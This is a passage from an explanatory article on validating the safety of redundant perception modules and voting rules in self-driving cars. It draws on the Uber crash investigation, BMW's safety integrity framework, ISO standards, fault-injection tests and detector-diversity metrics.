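When the system detected an emergency, it also deliberately held back the brakes for one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. Uber had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms, and the system did not warn the operator when the delay began.

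After the delay, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking couldn't, so the system sounded a warning and planned to slow gradually. The car was travelling at 63 km/h just before the impact. If it had braked at 7 m/s², the system's limit, as soon as the system detected the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 30 km/h. This estimate ignores the time brakes take to reach full force.

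The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. One reason was that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other. The other was that Volvo had not designed the brake unit to decide which command had priority if both systems sent one.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its own system would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but the results suggest that letting either system trigger the brakes could have saved her.

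Uber relied on the operator to step in. For most of the last six seconds before the impact, she was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact. The warning came only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to act on it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

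The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. She had been looking down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car had been moving on public roads. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works.

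After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber also let the system brake as hard as its limits allowed even if a collision was unavoidable, and left Volvo's emergency braking available while the car drove itself.

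## How can a voting rule be shown to be safe before it is used?

Uber corrected its software only after a person had died. To find such flaws earlier, a manufacturer can test the complete machine until its record is good enough, which requires few assumptions but an enormous amount of driving. It can instead measure each module separately and calculate how often the vote will fail. This takes far less driving, but only if the modules' errors are close to independent.

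### Why testing the whole machine takes so long

A machine that fails with probability p per trial gets through N trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below p, testers need this probability to be at most 5%, which gives

N ≥ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) applied this formula to fatal accidents in Germany. They estimated that human drivers cover at least 250 million kilometres for each death they cause. In their most favourable case, a self-driving car must be ten times as safe, and perception errors may cause half of the remaining deaths. The car would then have to drive 15 billion kilometres without a fatal perception error. Labelling one image for every ten metres would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

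Two separate perception modules could reduce this distance to about 520,000 kilometres if either can detect a hazard alone and their errors are independent. The car then fails only when both modules fail, so testers only have to show that each fails less than once in about 70,000 kilometres.

In experiments on small images, however, the errors of even the most different networks had a correlation of about 0.6. At that correlation, if errors are rare, the second network shares about 60% of the first one's errors. Each network then has to be almost as reliable as the whole car, so the saving disappears. Training the networks to err on different images reduced the average correlation to zero, but it also made each network less accurate.

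Testers also have to decide what counts as one trial. A thousand frames of the same parked lorry are closer to one trial than to a thousand. For tests of lidar detectors, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) therefore counts each recorded sequence as one trial, unless testers can show that the frames are independent. Even for an error limit of 1%, the method needs more sequences than there are in the validation sets of KITTI and nuScenes, two widely used collections of driving data.

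*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways to shorten road tests. Several looked promising, but none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### BMW's calculation

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It is a Level 3 system, so drivers can look away but have to take over when the car signals them to. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, from March 2025, describes how BMW argued that the system was safe enough to sell.

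The framework's example is a simplified car with radar, camera and lidar channels. Each channel tracks objects using its own sensor and checks whether the car is keeping a safe distance, which depends on speed. If an object in the lane is too close, the channel requests emergency braking, and the car brakes if at least two channels request it. A separate "comfort channel" does the normal driving, so the vote matters only when that channel does not react strongly enough.

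The real system uses the three checks slightly differently, switching the car to a safe fallback path if it violates the safety limits of two or more channels, much as in Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback rule.

In one example, engineers record 1,000 encounters with pedestrians. The three channels miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. BMW estimates each failure rate as

(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

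This is the estimate behind the earlier Bayesian weights with α = β = 1. It gives p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. If the errors are independent, the vote fails with probability

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 0.000011

or 1.1 in 100,000. To get the same estimate by testing the whole system as a black box, engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops without a failure. Testing the channels separately therefore reduces the data by a factor of about 100. (To be 95% sure that the vote fails no more often than this, a black-box test would need about 270,000 stops.)

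These numbers illustrate the method but don't measure how reliable BMW's cars are. According to the framework, its examples sacrifice realism, particularly in their numerical values. It also reports that the system is performing as expected on the road, but gives no failure rates.

### Where the saving comes from

The 1,000 encounters alone do not support a failure rate of 1.1 in 100,000. If no two channels missed the same pedestrian, the vote succeeded all 1,000 times, and its failure rate by BMW's formula is 1/1002, or about 100 in 100,000. The rest of the improvement, from 100 to 1.1, comes from assuming that the channels fail independently.

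The test is also unlikely to reveal that this assumption is wrong. Suppose that once in 10,000 encounters, something makes all three channels miss the pedestrian. The vote then fails about ten times as often as calculated, but 1,000 encounters have only a 10% chance of including such a case. Engineers would need about as many encounters to count joint failures directly as they would for a black-box test, because the vote fails exactly when at least two channels fail together.

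BMW therefore supports the assumption through the design. The channels use different kinds of sensor, and BMW's example calls for training them on separate data and checking the training tools for errors that could affect all of them. These measures give a reasonable basis for expecting fewer shared errors, but they do not show that there are none. The channels also need an estimate of where the lane is, and the example leaves out errors in that estimate. If all three channels use the same estimate, one wrong lane boundary could make them all ignore the same vehicle.

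### How BMW looks for shared influences

Under BMW's framework, engineers look for influences that affect several channels at once, rather than only assuming that the channels are independent. In one example, radar and lidar both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from the background. To find such influences, engineers list everything that might affect a channel and then run experiments on a test track.

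The design of the experiments affects which factors appear to matter. In one example, engineers study how far away a channel detects a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. They vary the vehicle's sideways position, its angle, the speed of their own car and the amount of rain. First they change one factor at a time and keep the others at their low values. After 100 runs, only position and speed seem to matter. Then they test all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each. These 96 runs show that the angle matters too.

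The example uses simulated data, so the right answer is known:

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + random error

Here x₁ is the position, x₂ the angle and x₃ the speed, and each is −1 for its low value and +1 for its high value. The two terms with x₂ cancel out at low speed, so changing the angle has no effect, but at high speed they add up to −4x₂, the largest effect of all. The first experiment varied the angle only at low speed, so it could not detect this. A factor with a weak influence on each channel can also matter if it affects several, so BMW recommends keeping such factors in the model.

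The engineers then draw a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each influence to whatever it affects. In the blocked-lane example, arrows run from position, angle and speed to all three channels. The engineers assume that the channels are independent once these conditions are known, not that they are independent in general.

A vote can fail far more often when the channels' misses fall in the same encounters. Suppose the channels again fail in 1, 2 and 3 of 1,000 encounters, but all the misses happen in the 5% of encounters where the vehicle stands at a sharp angle. In those encounters, the channels fail 2%, 4% and 6% of the time. The vote now fails in about 22 of 100,000 encounters overall instead of 1.1, although each channel's overall failure rate is the same.

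The influences can also depend on each other. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detection and long braking distances tend to occur together. BMW models such links with copulas, which separate how each quantity varies from how the quantities vary together:

1. Fit a distribution to each quantity, such as the blocking vehicle's position.
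2. Replace each measured value with its percentile in that distribution.
3. Fit a model of how the percentiles move together.

BMW's examples use a Gaussian copula, which uses a single correlation to describe how each pair of quantities is related. In this model, the relationship weakens as the values become more extreme. If two sensors' errors are only weakly related on ordinary days but both become very large in a snowstorm, a Gaussian copula fitted mostly to ordinary days will underestimate how often both sensors fail together.

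Finally, BMW simulates many encounters. Each of the three channels requests braking at some distance from the obstacle, and the car brakes when the second request arrives, which is at the median distance. At 60 km/h, with braking at 7 m/s² and no delay, the car needs about 20 metres to stop. If the second request comes at 15 metres, the car still hits the obstacle, but at about 30 km/h. In a simple count of hits and misses, this would be a total failure.

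In the blocked-lane example, 100,000 simulated encounters give a rate of severe or fatal injuries of about 1.1 per million hours, more than seven times the rate for human drivers in the example. Vehicles block the lane because traffic beside it is congested, so BMW's remedy is to limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in neighbouring lanes, rather than to introduce a new voting rule.

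### What the standards require of redundant modules

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address different causes of a wrong vote. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) covers faults such as a software bug or a broken chip. Part 9 requires engineers to analyse dependent failures. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* distinguishes cascading failures, such as when the fusion module repeats the camera module's error, from common cause failures, such as when fog affects several sensors. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs*, engineers may treat elements as independent only after confirming that no dependent failure could violate a safety requirement.

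ISO 26262 lets designers split a requirement between sufficiently independent elements and develop each to a lower integrity level on the scale from A to D. For example, two elements at level B can together meet a requirement at level D. But each element must be able to meet the original requirement alone.

BMW objects that perception channels can never qualify for a lower integrity level, because every camera channel sometimes misses a vehicle and so none can meet the requirement "avoid the collision" alone. In BMW's example, all three channels therefore have to keep the full integrity level, even though the vote would stop a software error in one of them from affecting the car.

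The objection and the rule both have some merit. Suppose a software error stops the best of the three channels in the pedestrian example from detecting anyone. The car then brakes only if both of the other channels detect the pedestrian, so it fails to brake in 0.5% of encounters, about 450 times as often as before. A vote can therefore protect well against rare misses but badly against a lasting fault in one channel combined with a miss in another. BMW's framework proposes calculating this combined risk, but says that a revised standard would first have to settle the assumptions behind the calculation.

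The second document, ISO 21448, covers cases where nothing is broken. ISO (2022) calls the causes "functional insufficiencies", which include both incomplete specifications and components that do not perform well enough. Examples include a camera network that misses a fallen ladder and Uber's failure to plan for people crossing away from a pedestrian crossing. Betschinske and colleagues explain that in the standard's example for automatic braking, the system must not brake without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. BMW complains that the standard is vague about how designers should turn such limits for the whole car into limits for each component.

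The third, ISO/PAS 8800, applies to AI components, and its scope includes wrong outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors (ISO, 2024). According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends redundancy, robustness tests and more varied training data. BMW points out that it assumes designers already have a performance target for each AI component, so it does not fill the gap in ISO 21448.

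ISO is revising these documents, but no revision had appeared by late 2026:

- For the part of ISO 26262 on splitting requirements, ISO closed comments on a second working draft in March 2026. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) does not expect the new edition before 2027.
- For ISO 21448, ISO began studying a working draft in July 2026.
- For ISO/PAS 8800, ISO abandoned a proposed second part with general requirements in March 2026. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists a technical report that ISO's committee began in June 2026.

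### Breaking the vote on purpose

Engineers can also test the vote directly by injecting faults. This shows what the car does if a fault occurs, but not how often the fault will occur.

The simplest test forces one module at a time to give a fixed answer, whatever is on the road. The table shows the results for the example car with its original weights of 0.45 for fusion, 0.35 for the camera and 0.20 for the map. As before, the modules are right 95%, 85% and 75% of the time, and their errors are independent.

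| Injected fault | Misses, threshold 0.40 | False alarms, threshold 0.40 | Misses, threshold 0.50 | False alarms, threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.6% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Fusion always reports "clear" | 36.3% | 3.8% | 36.3% | 3.8% |
| Fusion always reports "hazard" | 0% | 100% | 3.8% | 36.3% |
| Camera always reports "clear" | 5.0% | 5.0% | 28.8% | 1.3% |
| Camera always reports "hazard" | 1.3% | 28.8% | 1.3% | 28.8% |
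| Map always reports "clear" | 5.0% | 5.0% | 19.3% | 0.8% |
| Map always reports "hazard" | 0.8% | 19.3% | 0.8% | 19.3% |

With the lower threshold, the car still performs fairly well if the camera or map module goes blind, but a faulty fusion module can make it brake constantly. With the higher threshold, no single module can cause constant braking, but a blind camera module raises misses from 5% to 29%. A test without faults would not reveal this difference.

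Real faults are often less obvious than a stuck module. *FaultGene* (2026) describes tests that delay sensor data, shift a sensor's recorded position or angle, and flip single bits in the processors. A wrong sensor position is especially hard to detect because, as *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes, it makes objects appear in the wrong place while each sensor still seems healthy.

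The timing of injected faults also matters. The flaw behind Qantas Flight 72 appeared only when two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, so a test that injected one spike at a time would not have found it.

Engineers should also test what happens when modules fail together. With three modules and six types of fault, there are 18 single faults but 108 combinations of faults in two modules, even without varying their timing. A two-of-three vote can't correct two modules that give the same wrong answer, so these tests should check whether anything outside the vote detects the problem and whether the car can still reach a safe state. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* warns that detectors designed for single faults may miss combined ones.

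Engineers can test the weights by changing each one slightly and checking which decisions change. In the example car with a threshold of 0.40, the fusion module can no longer trigger the brakes alone if its weight falls by more than 11%, and the camera module can trigger them alone if its weight rises by about 14%. If the weights are uncertain by 15%, then, engineers don't know which modules can stop the car alone. For three yes-or-no modules, a short calculation can find all these limits.

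Near-ties need separate tests because a small disturbance can reverse the decision. Engineers can search recorded drives for moments when the total was close to the threshold, then replay them with slightly darker images or a delay of a tenth of a second. BMW stores its test-track recordings so it can run each new version of the software on them. But a recording can't show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier, so engineers need a simulation for that.

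### How much could any vote achieve?

A poor test result can come from the modules or from the rule that combines them. In October 2026, Nagao and Machida proposed two metrics that separate these causes for object detectors. For each image, they list all the real objects and all the false detections. Then they calculate

- Cov_OD, the share of items on this list that at least one detector gets right
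- Cer_OD, the share that all the detectors get right

and average each share over all the images. A detector gets a false detection "right" by not reporting it. No voting rule can be right more often than Cov_OD, and no sensible rule should be right less often than Cer_OD.

The same idea works for the example car. At least one of its three modules is right in 99.8% of cases, which is the upper limit, and all three are right in 60.6%. The best weighted vote is right in only 95% because it can't always identify the correct module.

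Nagao and Machida tested seven detectors in a driving simulator. The table shows some of the 35 possible groups of three. The last column gives mean average precision after a majority vote.

| Detectors | Cov_OD | Cer_OD | Precision, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR, FCOS, SSD | 0.947 | 0.641 | 0.557 |
| RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS | 0.942 | 0.689 | 0.571 |
| YOLOv8n, YOLOv5n, YOLOv11n | 0.869 | 0.733 | 0.494 |

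The three YOLO detectors, which have similar designs, shared more errors and had a lower upper limit. But the group with the highest limit did not produce the best majority vote. Across all 35 groups, the correlation between Cov_OD and precision was 0.61 for a majority vote and 0.72 for a rule that keeps every object any detector reports. RetinaNet alone scored 0.588, higher than a majority vote in any group of three, so a high Cov_OD does not guarantee that voting helps.

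Nagao and Machida describe a high Cov_OD with a fairly low Cer_OD as ideal, because a low Cer_OD indicates that the detectors differ. That advice is questionable because three perfect detectors would score 1 on both metrics. Also, if two groups of detectors have the same Cov_OD, the one with the higher Cer_OD leaves fewer disagreements for the vote to resolve.

Even in the best group, all three detectors were wrong on about 5% of items. This figure is useful for comparing groups of detectors, but an average over 2,000 simulated images can't show whether a vote fails once in 100,000 encounters. Both metrics also count every error equally, whether the detectors miss a pedestrian in front of the car or a parked car far from the road.
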